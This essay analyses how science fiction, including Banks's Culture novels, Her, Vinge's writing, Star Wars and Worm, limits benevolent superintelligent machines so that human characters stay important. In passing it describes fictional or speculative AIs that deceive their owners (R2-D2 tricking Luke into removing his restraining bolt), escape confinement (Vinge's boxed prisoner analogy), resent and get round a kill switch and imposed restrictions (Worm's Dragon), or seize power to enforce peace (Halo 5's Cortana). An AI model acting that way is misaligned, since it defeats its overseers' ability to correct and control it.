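# How fiction about benevolent superintelligence keeps humans relevant

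## Why a helpful superintelligence is hard to put in a story

Science fiction has many machines that are far more capable than people and wish them well. The Minds that run the Culture, the interstellar society of Iain M. Banks's novels, are perhaps the most fully worked-out example. Another is the operating system that a lonely man falls in love with in the film *Her* (2013), and the helpful droids and ship computers of space adventure are less powerful examples. Such machines are difficult to write about because they could settle most of the plot by themselves. So writers limit them, send them away, bind them with rules or set the story somewhere they cannot reach. These choices keep the human characters important, and they also shape how readers and viewers imagine life with a powerful and friendly AI.

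Suppose a human agent of the Culture is hiding in a cellar on a planet at war while soldiers search the nearby houses. The starship that brought her is in orbit, and it is fond of her. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* puts the abilities of the largest ships at those of a large state, and arguably of a whole planet, and describes a technique for moving things almost instantly through hyperspace. Such a ship could lift the agent out of the cellar before the soldiers reached the door, and could probably stop the war within days. That would end the scene almost immediately, so the writer has to explain why the ship doesn't do it.

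A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task, so a program that surpasses them only at chess does not count. A benevolent or aligned AI has goals that include the good of the people it affects, and it acts on those goals. AI researchers often use "aligned" more narrowly, for a system that does what its developers or users intend. A machine that overrules its owner for his own good would not be aligned in this sense, but it might still be benevolent. The ship in orbit spoils the scene because it is both superintelligent and benevolent; neither quality alone would be enough.

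A relevance device is any story element that keeps human choices decisive even though a far more capable, well-meaning machine exists or could exist. A jammer that lets soldiers block a superintelligent ship is a relevance device, and so is a treaty that forbids the ship to meddle. If a novel is set thousands of years into a spacefaring future and nobody has ever managed to build such a ship, that absence is also a relevance device.

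### The Culture and *Her*

Banks published his Culture novels between 1987 and 2012. In his account the Culture began about nine thousand years ago, when space-dwelling groups from seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation. It now has some thirty trillion people, no money and no laws. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star, and many others on ships several kilometres long. Minds, the Culture's superintelligent AIs, run the ships and, as a rule, the Orbitals, where a single Mind may manage transport, manufacturing and communications for billions of inhabitants. People live for three and a half to four centuries and do only the work they enjoy. Starships don't need their human crews, whose status Banks described as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Minds are kind without being compelled to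 be, because Banks built the society on the assumption, which he thought quite possible, that AIs would agree to further the aims of the civilisation they came from. The Culture deals with other civilisations through a branch called Contact. Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, sends humans and drones (robots of roughly human intelligence) to do the delicate and dirty work. A whole civilisation or a single Mind can also leave the material universe for good, which the novels call Subliming.

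*Her*, written and directed by Spike Jonze, is set in Los Angeles in the near future. Theodore Twombly writes personal letters for other people. His marriage is ending, and the danger he faces is loneliness. He buys a new operating system advertised as a consciousness. It talks to him through an earpiece, names itself Samantha after reading a book of baby names in a fraction of a second, and clears out his email. Samantha can do in seconds what he has put off for years. Later she sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who takes them. Theodore and Samantha fall in love. She keeps growing, composes music and holds thousands of other conversations while she talks to him, but Theodore remains one man in one apartment. The film ends when the operating systems leave.

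### The helper who removes the plot

Most stories depend on obstacles. A character wants something, an obstacle stands in the way, and readers care about the outcome because the character is enough like them to fail. A capable and well-meaning helper removes the obstacle. Even a helper far short of superintelligence can cause this problem. Since mobile phones became common, thriller writers have had to explain why the heroine has no signal. A Culture ship makes the problem worse because it can also provide medical care and military force.

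Most ordinary plots don't work in Banks's Culture. A murder mystery needs a murderer who might escape, but every citizen carries a terminal, a device in constant touch with the local Mind. Anyone who does kill gets a slap-drone, a robot that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. No one has a reason to steal, because anyone can have anything by asking. Banks explained that most would-be tyrants end up absorbed in elaborate games of conquest, and if one gets a ship and leaves to become the god of some backward planet, Contact can follow and stop him. Disease and injury provide little drama either, since nearly everyone inherits an improved immune system and a body that recovers from wounds that would kill an unmodified human.

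A helpful superintelligence leaves characters little to fight over. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs retells an episode from *Look to Windward* (2000) in which billions of people want to attend a concert in person but only a stadium's worth can. They begin to barter for tickets, inviting people they cannot stand to dinner, and some even agree to go camping. The episode is funny, but a war novel needs a more serious conflict. Jacobs noticed that Contact, the Culture's branch for dealing with other civilizations, has a leading part in all the Culture novels he discussed. He explained that Contact is where the conflict is and "conflict is where the stories are".

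A helpful superintelligence is hard to put in a story because it can remove the obstacles the plot depends on. A hostile one is itself an obstacle, about the largest a writer could ask for, which may help explain why the murderous computer is such a familiar figure. Some obstacles remain even with a helpful machine. In *Her*, Samantha can get Theodore's letters published, but she cannot restore his marriage without overriding what his wife wants, and she cannot grieve for him. A capable helper weakens stories about love, loss or friendship less than stories about bombs, because the hero wants another person's free choice or a change in himself. This is partly why *Her* can keep Samantha present for nearly two hours. A thriller would have to explain by the second act why she had not already solved the hero's problem.

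### The mind that the writer cannot think through

A second difficulty would remain even if every plot had room for a helpful machine. A writer has to decide what a superintelligence does and says, but would need to be about as smart as the machine to predict its behavior reliably. The American novelist Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) encountered this problem before he finished high school and thought harder about it than most of his colleagues. He was also a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*.

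Vernor Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962 he wanted to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. He planned the story carefully and described it at length to his younger sister, who told him it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, which was only the test animal. So Vinge wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the important one about the man. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, and it appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!".

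The hero of Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" is Norman, a chimpanzee who lives in a secret laboratory under Michigan with his brain linked to a powerful computer. The computer is mistakenly left connected to the central files of the United States government, and within six weeks Norman has absorbed everything in them. In less than six hours, he then escapes from the most secure site in the country and deduces the existence of a spy network that the security services have missed. Vinge already needed to limit Norman to make the story work. Norman has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, and his link to the computer fails with distance, so his mind breaks down when he runs too far. The general in charge admits that the army caught him largely by accident, and argues that nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and plan to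 do the same to one of their leaders, and he realizes that his own side will have to do it first. The story ends before either side creates a superhuman person.

Vinge wrote that he never produced the sequel about that person, but that he "once" tried "something similar". Campbell rejected that story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The only evidence for the exchange is Vinge's own recollection, written decades later, and he quoted only the opening of the letter. The hero of the rejected story seems to have been an enhanced human rather than a machine, but Campbell's objection concerns how clever the character is, so it would apply to a machine too.

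Vinge concluded that writers should keep their "supermen offstage", or else show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". He added an option that Campbell had never mentioned, the superman who has gone senile, which an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used to good effect.

The general argument came much later, in Vinge's (1993) *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge claimed that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He reasoned that such minds would speed up progress, including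 the creation of still greater minds. He took this step from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it the last invention that people would need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the point where this process makes the old models of the future fail.

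Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of approaching superhuman intelligence. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science, write specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to beings beyond humanity, and by 1993 Vinge thought that even an empire within one solar system did. Vinge, who loved such empires, told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that this was sad, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

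How hard a superintelligence is to imagine depends on how it surpasses us. Vinge distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity when discussing whether people could lock up a superhuman machine and use its answers safely. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. A weakly superhuman mind is like this prisoner's, human in quality but much faster than its captors'. Strong superhumanity requires more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce a single human insight. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought it the better guide to the future and complained that many speculations about superintelligence had the weak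 kind in mind.

This distinction is useful to novelists, though Vinge did not say so explicitly. An author can fake weak superhumanity by taking time. If a character thinks a million times faster than the author, a year of plotting can become a brilliant improvisation that takes the character about half a minute. Extra time does not help with strong superhumanity, because a human could no more reach its insights by thinking longer than a dog could reach human ones.

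Vinge's case for the wall rests on comparisons between species. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said that Mark Twain, brought to the present by a time machine, would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, while nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that a superintelligence is as far above people as people are above goldfish. A doubter can answer that humans have language and abstract reasoning, which goldfish lack, and that a mind with those tools may be able to follow an explanation it could never have found. In the 1993 paper, Vinge conceded that he could offer only analogies for life after the Singularity.

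The two difficulties are also connected. A beginner watching a grandmaster play another beginner cannot predict the next move but can predict who will win. Similarly, a writer may have no idea how the ship above the cellar would get the agent out, but can be fairly sure that it would. The writer can foresee the happy outcome that ruins the suspense, but not the steps a benevolent superintelligence would take to reach it.

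Vinge found the future no easier to picture if superintelligence was kind. Near the end of the paper, he asked what people should want if they could have their most extravagant hopes. For those who stayed unaltered, he hoped for benign treatment and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", so they would at most seem to be in charge. He found the philosophical problems intimidating even in this "brightest and kindest world". A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after thousands of years, and one that did grow might have little fellow-feeling for what it once was.

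### The bag of tricks

Vinge annotated the paper ten years later, and an anthology reprinted the annotated text as *Technological Singularity* (2013). In it he stood by his dates and distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts for decades or more than a century. He was thinking about planning and safety, but the distinction also matters to fiction, because only a soft takeoff leaves a long stretch of history in which people still make the decisions. He also wrote that by then you could sort space adventure stories by how their authors deal with the plausibility of superhuman machines, and that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

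Vinge described the same habit to Blaschke that year. He said that hard science fiction writers often slip something into the background to keep the story intelligible: superhuman intelligences have not come along, or something holds them offstage by force, or they are "otherwise constrained, so you can still have a story about human-size characters". Vinge used such devices himself. One he named was a disaster that sets civilisation back technologically. Another was in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature vary across the galaxy and superhuman minds cannot exist in some regions. He told Lightspeed that he made this "magical assumption" to get around the limits that the Singularity sets for writers.

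Vinge was talking about superhuman minds in general, friendly or not. When the mind is friendly, a device may solve one of the two difficulties and leave the other. If a superintelligent ship has promised not to interfere, it no longer ends the plot, but the author still has to write its dialogue. Setting the story in a galaxy where no such ship can exist avoids both difficulties. Many works use more than one device, and the Culture novels alone supply four of the examples below.

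| Device | What it does to the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained limit | The machine fails at something, or never tries something, that its other feats suggest it could do | In *Look to Windward*, the Minds do not foresee that their secret meddling will start a civil war among a people called the Chelgrians; Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, found no explanation for the lapse |
| Need for human agents | The machine has the power but works through people | In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Special Circumstances employs a human outsider, Cheradenine Zakalwe |
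| Self-restraint | The machine could act, and a rule, promise or custom holds it back | Culture citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations, and it appears to comply |
| Departure | The machine leaves, falls silent or passes to another plane of existence | The operating systems go away at the end of *Her* |
| Removal from the setting | The machine cannot exist in the place or time of the story, or no longer does | In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, physics rules out superhuman minds in the inner parts of the galaxy |
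| Frontier setting | The machine stays powerful at home while the story takes place beyond its territory | In *The Player of Games* (1988), a Culture citizen named Gurgeh travels to a foreign empire to play its national game |
| Care shown as horror | The machine uses its full power to look after people, and its care is the threat | In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people forbid them anything that might hurt them |

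## Droids, ship computers and other friendly machines with unexplained limits

The easiest way to keep a capable machine from ending the plot is to let it do less than it apparently could, without mentioning it. A capability ceiling is a limit on what a fictional machine can do, or on what people use it for, that the writer explains weakly or not at all. Some ceilings are missing abilities, which the machine lacks without anyone wondering why, as when a robot speaks every language in the galaxy but has no useful ideas about the war. Others are unused abilities, where the audience has watched the machine do something astonishing and the characters then carry on as though it couldn't. A generous viewer can excuse a missing ability by assuming that the builders ran into some technical difficulty, but an unused ability is harder to excuse because it means that people own something enormously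 valuable and don't use it.

### Porters, translators and mechanics

The robots of *Star Wars*, the film series that George Lucas began in 1977, are called droids. C-3PO, a gold humanoid, specializes in etiquette and translation and is fluent in more than six million forms of communication. R2-D2 is a squat repair droid who also navigates for small fighter ships. Both have opinions and get nervous, and R2-D2 can plan. In the first film, he wears a bolt that keeps him from running away. He claims to Luke Skywalker, a farm boy whose uncle has just bought the droid, that the bolt interferes with a recording Luke wants to see. Luke removes it, and R2-D2 runs away to deliver a message.

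A machine that can keep a goal secret and trick a human to reach it is far more capable than a forklift, yet the droids remain porters, translators and mechanics. C-3PO knows the languages and manners of almost everyone, but nobody in the original films sends him to negotiate a treaty or asks him what the enemy might be thinking.

Some droids have grander jobs, such as the medical droid that gives Luke a new hand in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980) and the droid generals that command armies in the animated series *The Clone Wars*. According to the films' background material, droids are limited because manufacturers give most of them only enough processing power for their function, and most lack true sentience. A droid can develop a personality as it gathers experience, so owners wipe its memory periodically to prevent this.

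That explanation works fairly well for a new droid but badly for R2-D2, who keeps his memory at the end of *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), when C-3PO loses his. R2-D2 then spends decades of war, espionage and politics beside the people who make the decisions. By the logic of the background material, he should have become someone whose advice generals would want, but in the last film he is still a mechanic.

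The computer of the starship Enterprise, in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), seems at first to have even less of an inner life. It has a pleasant voice, tells the crew where a colleague is, looks things up and makes tea. In the episode "Elementary, Dear Data" (December 1988), Data, an android officer, plays Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room that produces convincing simulations. He has memorized all the stories, so he solves the case within minutes, which spoils the game for his friend Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer. The ship's doctor claims that Data could never solve a mystery whose ending he didn't already know. To settle the matter, La Forge asks the computer for a new mystery with an adversary capable of defeating Data.

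In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Elementary, Dear Data", Geordi La Forge asks the ship's computer for an adversary capable of defeating Data, who is playing Sherlock Holmes in a simulation. He meant one capable of defeating Holmes, but the computer takes the request literally. It creates a Professor Moriarty who knows he is inside a simulation, can call on the computer and soon reaches the controls that keep the ship stable. Captain Jean-Luc Picard has to enter the simulation and talk to him. Moriarty asks to live in the real world. Picard answers that nobody knows how to do that yet, saves the program and promises to bring him back if anyone finds a way.

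So one spoken sentence was enough for the computer to create a mind that could outwit the cleverest officer on board. Until then, a viewer could assume the computer was a good search engine that lacked this ability. The crew hardly uses the ability afterwards, although they could ask for a physician who could cure the latest plague or a strategist who could beat the enemy fleet.

The writers occasionally returned to the idea. In "Booby Trap" (1989), La Forge has the computer simulate an expert engineer to help him free the trapped ship, but he decides against letting the computer fly it out, and Picard steers by hand. *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001) has a holographic doctor as a regular character, but the ship's computer never takes on a larger role. The original series had offered a possible reason for this limit in "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), in which an experimental machine takes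 over an earlier Enterprise and turns lethal during a war game. Starfleet might well have learned from that, but nobody in the 1988 episode mentions it.

### The owner who never has the machine do his job

In *Her*, the AI's unused ability is obvious throughout the film. The economist Robin Hanson complained about this in *Her Isn't Realistic* (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found the film engaging and well crafted, and allowed that it may accurately describe how someone would respond to a particular sort of AI. But he disagreed with people who praised it as a realistic portrayal of AI, because he thought it showed nothing like what human-level AI would do to the world.

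In the film *Her*, Theodore pays a small amount for an AI operating system far more powerful than most human minds, and he uses it mainly to chat. He doesn't have it do his job, and he and all his friends keep earning good money at work that no AI takes over. After a few months the operating systems upgrade themselves and depart, refusing to leave copies behind.

Hanson offered two comparisons. One was a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg cuts a big hole in the ship, and the only result is that passengers have to walk around it and get some welcome fresh air. The other was a world where children can buy nuclear weapons at the drugstore for a dollar each. A few children use theirs to dig a fun cave, then all the world's nuclear weapons accidentally go missing, and the story ends. Samantha is kind, but Hanson's point requires only that she be cheap and powerful. Anything with those two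 properties would affect wages and employment, even if it wasn't dangerous.

Theodore's job widens the gap. According to The New Atlantis, his firm sells computer-generated letters made to look handwritten. The employees only compose them. Samantha, who gets his letters published, could surely do that too, and his employer could presumably replace the whole office with one copy of her. It is hard to argue that customers insist on human sincerity, since they already pay a stranger to write personal letters for them.

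In partial defense, one commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the AIs had only recently reached the market, and companies take time to reorganize around a new machine. The commenter expected desk jobs to disappear in the end, because software without a body is "just copy and paste". A delay of some months could explain why Theodore still has his job, but not why he, his boss and his friends never worry about him losing it.

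Jonze had a reason to leave the economy alone in *Her*. His subject is a lonely man, and if Theodore lost his income, the film would have to be about that instead. But the omission makes the film rather soothing. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which called the story "dangerously insidious", observed that Theodore and his friends end the film better off for their time in an AI-mediated world.

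For contrast, Hanson recommended Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Its robots are worth a lot of money and displace human workers. Their abilities improve gradually, their minds are alien beneath a human-looking surface, and people don't empathize with them much. He also listed mistakes in the film, including robots that need no power supply and the suggestion that love is much harder to mimic than lust. The complaint about jobs holds whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, but his praise for Spielberg's gradual progress depends on his own forecast. Vinge took a hard takeoff seriously, and on that view the sudden ascent in *Her* is among its more plausible features.

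### A test for unused ability

Hanson's way of reading a film works on other stories. A reader notes what the machine does on screen, what it costs and how many there are, and lists what else the same ability would let its owner, a rival or a thief do. The reader then looks for signs of those uses in the setting, such as a vanished trade, a law, a lock on a door or a habit of suspicion. If there are none, the reader looks for a stated reason and asks whether it explains their absence.

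In the first *Star Wars* film, the heroes hide aboard the Death Star, the Empire's giant battle station, after its tractor beam drags in their ship. R2-D2 plugs himself into a wall socket.

In Star Wars, R2-D2 plugs into the Death Star's network and is reading it within moments. He finds out where the tractor beam gets its power and which detention block holds Princess Leia, who is awaiting execution. Later, when Luke radios an order, R2-D2 stops the trash compactor that is about to crush his friends. He is an ordinary model that Luke's uncle bought secondhand from scavengers.

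A droid that can look up a prisoner and switch off heavy machinery from another floor might also be able to unlock her cell, forge an order for her transfer, disable the cameras or set off an alarm at the far end of the station. The rebels could smuggle a repair droid into every Imperial base, and the Empire could do the same to the rebels.

Star Wars explains why R2-D2 doesn't switch off the tractor beam. Someone has to cut the power at a terminal, so Obi-Wan Kenobi walks there and does it by hand. Otherwise, the film shows little sign that anyone guards against droids. Imperial troops hunt R2-D2 and his companion, but only for the stolen plans R2-D2 carries. The Death Star's computer socket accepts an unfamiliar droid without a password. Earlier, an Imperial gunner lets the droids' escape pod go because his instruments show no life aboard. People have lived with thinking machines for generations,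 yet the gunner doesn't consider that a droid might have been sent on a mission.

In *Star Wars* (1977), R2-D2 can connect to the Death Star's computer network, but most of this ability goes unused. Luke and his friends shoot their way into the cell block while R2-D2 is plugged in upstairs, and nobody asks whether he can open the door. *Rogue One* (2016), set shortly before, is more consistent with what droids can do, because the rebels have reprogrammed an Imperial security droid and take him on the raid to steal the Death Star plans.

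A fan can explain the rest, for instance by supposing that the cells run on a separate circuit. The test can't rule out such explanations and only shows how many the audience has to supply. It also doesn't work for a missing ability, since nobody can trace the consequences of something the machine never did.

### Two machines whose limits have a reason

*Worm*, a superhero serial of about 1.7 million words, appeared online between 2011 and 2013. Its author, John McCrae, who writes as Wildbow, gave his friendly AI a long list of limits and named the man who imposed them. According to the fan-maintained Worm Wiki, the inventor Andrew Richter created Dragon to help with his work and to try out the emulation of a human mind. He was afraid of what she might become, so he wrote rules into her:

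- She cannot copy herself, create other AIs or even set up an assembly line, and if she finds another active version of herself she must shut down.
- She has to obey the authorities, which would include a despot who had seized the government, and to put human lives before her own.
- She cannot think faster than a set speed, much lower than the speed she could reach.
- She cannot edit her own code to remove a restriction. She may ask nobody but Richter to do it, and she has to fight anyone else who tries.

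Richter also made a kill switch and gave Dragon a blind spot so that she would never notice it. According to Worm Wiki, he meant to recalibrate her restrictions, but he died first, and he was the only person she was free to ask.

These rules explain the kind of limits that *Star Wars* leaves its readers to explain for themselves. Dragon is the best inventor in the world and can trace a person through security cameras in seconds, but Richter made it impossible for her to fill the sky with ten thousand copies of herself. She does far better than R2-D2 on the test for unused ability, because she uses the abilities he left her all over the setting. The authorities fund her in return for hacking and tracking, she runs their highest-security prison, and heroes who fight giant monsters wear her armbands, which call for help when the wearer goes down.

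The rules also give McCrae scenes he couldn't have had otherwise. Dragon has to lock up a woman named Canary who, she believes, doesn't deserve prison. She is willing to put human lives first but resents being ordered to, because she thinks a good deed isn't good if it is forced. She also needs a human to free her, and Colin Wallis, the hero she falls in love with, does so by rewriting her code. According to Worm Wiki, the change that frees her from the authorities leaves her unable to speak and with much less control over her movements. A later change restores her speech, but she can no longer be certain that her backups will load.

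Explaining a machine's limits also restricts what the author can write later. Nobody would mind if C-3PO turned up as an ambassador, but readers would object if Dragon opened a factory. The explanation also changes whose side the reader is on. Dragon compares Richter to a father who deliberately sterilizes and cripples his newborn child, and the comparison is persuasive because she is kind. But Richter wrote the rules before he could know that she would be. McCrae's readers can see her thoughts, so precautions that look cruel to them may have been reasonable for Richter, who couldn't.

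Cortana, in the *Halo* shooting games, is limited more by her nature than by anyone's fear of her. She is a military AI derived from the cloned brain of a scientist, Catherine Halsey, and she advises an armored soldier called the Master Chief. AIs of her kind last about seven years. As they accumulate knowledge, their thinking crowds out the functions that keep them running, a decline called rampancy. *Smart AI*, a page of the fan encyclopedia Halopedia, quotes Cortana's explanation, "We literally think ourselves to death," and compares the decline to a brain so busy with thought that it stops sending signals to the vital organs.

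Cortana, the AI in the *Halo* games, has a lifespan of about seven years, which makes a very capable machine mortal. By *Halo 4* (2012) she has outlived it and her mind is failing, and Master Chief's skill in combat can't help her. The game's creative director, Josh Holmes, drew on his own mother's dementia for the story.

The seven-year lifespan of AIs like Cortana explains why none of them accumulates a century of experience and ends up running human affairs, and Halopedia notes that it limits their development as independent beings. But it does little to explain why Cortana needs the Master Chief, since she could still win the war in her first year. Her more immediate limit is that she has no body, so somebody has to carry her to the next control room. She was given this limit for game design reasons. The studio, Bungie, wanted a guide who could steer players through open-ended missions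 without making them feel herded, and a guide who won the battles herself would have left the players nothing to do.

In *Halo 5* (2015), the writers removed the limit on Cortana's lifespan. She gains an unlimited one from an ancient alien archive, concludes that AIs should enforce peace throughout the galaxy, and becomes the enemy. The writers may have seen no place in a shooting game for a Cortana who was both unlimited and on the player's side. Accounts of the limit also conflict. One Halopedia page calls the seven-year lifespan unchangeable, while another reports that later generations of AIs managed to hold off rampancy.

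### Ceilings that real assistants have passed

In 2014 Microsoft released a virtual assistant named after Cortana. It set reminders and answered questions using a search engine, which is roughly what the Enterprise's computer does in routine use. Microsoft released the last version in 2023 and moved on to Copilot. The assistants on sale in 2026 translate between languages, as C-3PO does, though they know far fewer. They write and run computer programs, and they play Moriarty on request, although nobody has shown that such a character is aware of anything. They also write love letters on other people's behalf, in any tone requested, which is Theodore's whole job.

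## Why fictional superintelligences still send humans to do the work

In some stories, everyone knows that the machine could do the job better, yet it recruits a gambler or a mercenary. Writers usually give one of four reasons. A few people may have a talent that the machine lacks. The machine may want to hide its involvement, or think it bad manners to act openly. A law may bar it from doing the job itself. Or its builder may have designed it to give only hints.

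We can test these reasons by asking why the machine doesn't build and send an artificial person instead. The question is fair in the Culture novels because the Minds already talk to citizens through humanoid or android bodies called avatars (Katarzyna Fetlińska, *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, 2018).

### People who guess right

Banks tried explaining the need for humans by giving a few of them a rare talent in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel he published. The Culture is at war with the Idirans, and a Mind that escaped from them is hiding on a planet that a much older power has closed to both sides. To find out what the Idirans will do, the Culture asks Fal 'Ngeestra, a Referer. She is one of a few dozen people among the Culture's trillions who can predict events from incomplete facts. Referers are almost always right, and sometimes they do better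 than the Minds.

In 2010 a reader asked Banks why the Referers had disappeared from the later books. In SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, he called them "one of my weaker inventions". He thought it silly that AIs would still need such help after thousands of years of development, and said he had been uncomfortable with the idea. His explanation within the story was that the Minds have got better at this kind of guessing and no longer need the Referers.

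A sceptical Mind would first suspect that the Referers were lucky. If thirty trillion people each guessed the answers to forty yes-or-no questions, about twenty-seven of them would get all forty right by chance. Ten more questions would expose nearly all of those, since a lucky guesser has less than one chance in a thousand of getting the next ten right. So the Minds could confirm that a Referer's talent was real, but they could then study it too, and Banks told SFX that in the novel they were already doing so. A superintelligence that can recognise and study a human talent would probably not need thousands of years to match it.

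Isaac Asimov gave the robot R. Daneel Olivaw a similar adviser. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Golan Trevize, a politician from the planet Terminus, has a knack for reaching the right conclusion without enough evidence. The inhabitants of the planet Gaia, who share a single mind, ask him to choose whether the galaxy will become an empire built on technology, an empire run by people with mental powers, or one enormous shared mind like Gaia's. Trevize picks the shared mind without knowing why. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he searches for humanity's lost home planet, hoping to find out. On the Moon he meets Olivaw, who is some twenty thousand years old and has been secretly steering human history.

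Daneel has a duty to protect humanity as a whole. He can tell when a person is about to get hurt, but it's much harder for him to tell what would hurt a species. He set up Gaia partly to solve this problem, since a galaxy with one mind could be helped or harmed much as one person can. But he doesn't trust himself to decide whether everyone should join it, so he relies on Trevize's judgement.

This reason is somewhat better than the one for the Referers, because Daneel is choosing on behalf of beings unlike himself and might reasonably want a human to agree. But one man's agreement is not the galaxy's, and Daneel wanted Trevize because he tends to be right. Trevize's past successes concerned questions that had answers, but the results of this choice will take centuries to appear, so nobody can check whether he is right this time. At the end of the novel, Trevize works out his reason. The mathematics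 that people use to predict history assumes that humans are the only intelligent species, and a divided galaxy might not survive an invasion from outside. The argument is sensible, but it is hard to see why Daneel, after twenty thousand years, needed Trevize to think of it.

### The employees of Special Circumstances

The agents of Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, lasted much longer in the series than the Referers did, partly because Banks invented an agent before he invented the Culture. In Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012), he dated the first draft of *Use of Weapons* to 1974. He wanted its hero, Cheradenine Zakalwe, to be ruthless, sentimental and flawed but to work for people who were demonstrably good, and "the Culture grew around that requirement". He told Jude Roberts in a 2010 email interview that he first thought of the Culture as a solution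 to be used once, an employer that would give such a man "dirty but justified work". The Culture had to be able to prove, with statistics, that its interference was generally right. Banks therefore did not invent Zakalwe to keep humans relevant among superintelligent machines, though Zakalwe has to serve that purpose in the finished novel.

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath explains the name of the service, Special Circumstances. Its agents sometimes have to act against the Culture's own values, and calling the circumstances special is meant to keep those acts from setting a precedent.

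In *The Player of Games* (1988), the service uses Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players. The Empire of Azad chooses its emperor by a tournament in an enormously complicated game, also called Azad, which models the whole society. In the plot summary in EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks*, a drone blackmails Gurgeh into cooperating, and he travels to the empire to enter the tournament. Opponents collude against him, and others try to bribe or kill him. He reaches the final against the emperor, Nicosar, and realises that Contact planned his visit to discredit the game and, with it, the empire. Nicosar sees that he will lose, tries to burn Gurgeh to death and dies himself. Heath added that the emperor's defeat brings down the entire social structure.

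Gurgeh gives the Minds a victory that the empire has to take seriously. The Culture could win a war against Azad, but a war would kill many people and give the survivors someone to hate. In the tournament, the empire loses by its own rules. A machine could not have achieved this openly, because the empire doesn't regard machines as people, and the emperor's loss to a starship would have shown only that the ship was good at the game. Gurgeh has real talent, but he matters mainly because he is flesh and blood. His ship can also play the game, and it trains him on the voyage out.

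A machine double would have played better than Gurgeh and needed no blackmail. The main argument against sending one is the risk of discovery. If an imperial doctor found machinery under its skin, Nicosar's defeat would be dismissed as cheating, and the game might end up more respected than before. This is a decent reason, though the Culture could probably grow a body that would pass a medical examination. Honesty can't be the reason, because the Minds deceive Gurgeh throughout. The drone that travels with him as his adviser turns out to be the one that blackmailed him.

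In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the Culture employs an outsider, Zakalwe, for dirty tricks. According to EBSCO, Contact uses him because he lacks the moral qualms of most Culture people. His handler, Diziet Sma, sends him to a group of planets where he once helped the politician Tsoldrin Beychae establish forty years of peace. The peace is breaking down, Beychae has gone into seclusion, and only Zakalwe can persuade him to come out.

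Zakalwe is useful to the Minds because Beychae knows him and because he will do things that a Culture citizen would refuse to do. If he gets caught, he looks like a mercenary with his own motives, while a captured machine would point straight to the Culture, which is famous for its machines.

A double could supply the ruthlessness, and the Minds could give it a false biography. They could probably build one easily, since the Culture grows Zakalwe a new body in the novel after an enemy cuts off his head. In a passage that Heath quoted, Zakalwe makes an exception for pleasure but says of Culture people, "Their machines could do everything else much better than they could."

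Zakalwe's friendship with Beychae is harder to replace. A perfect imitation of Zakalwe might persuade Beychae just as well, but only by exploiting his trust in the real man. If Beychae found out, he would have good reason to abandon the peace. The Minds might also consider this a nastier trick than sending the real Zakalwe with a hidden agenda. Banks can therefore justify the visit quite well, but he has more trouble justifying the shooting that goes with it.

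In his essay on the Culture, Banks gave a different reason for having human agents. People who only enjoyed themselves would find life a little empty, so they need Contact's good works to "feel vicariously useful". On this account, using human agents benefits the people at home rather than the mission. That explains why the Culture would want some of its own citizens to serve, but not why it hires an outsider like Zakalwe or blackmails Gurgeh. His explanation has also made readers suspicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), complained that the humans get token roles, and a 2025 essay described Special Circumstances as a sham.

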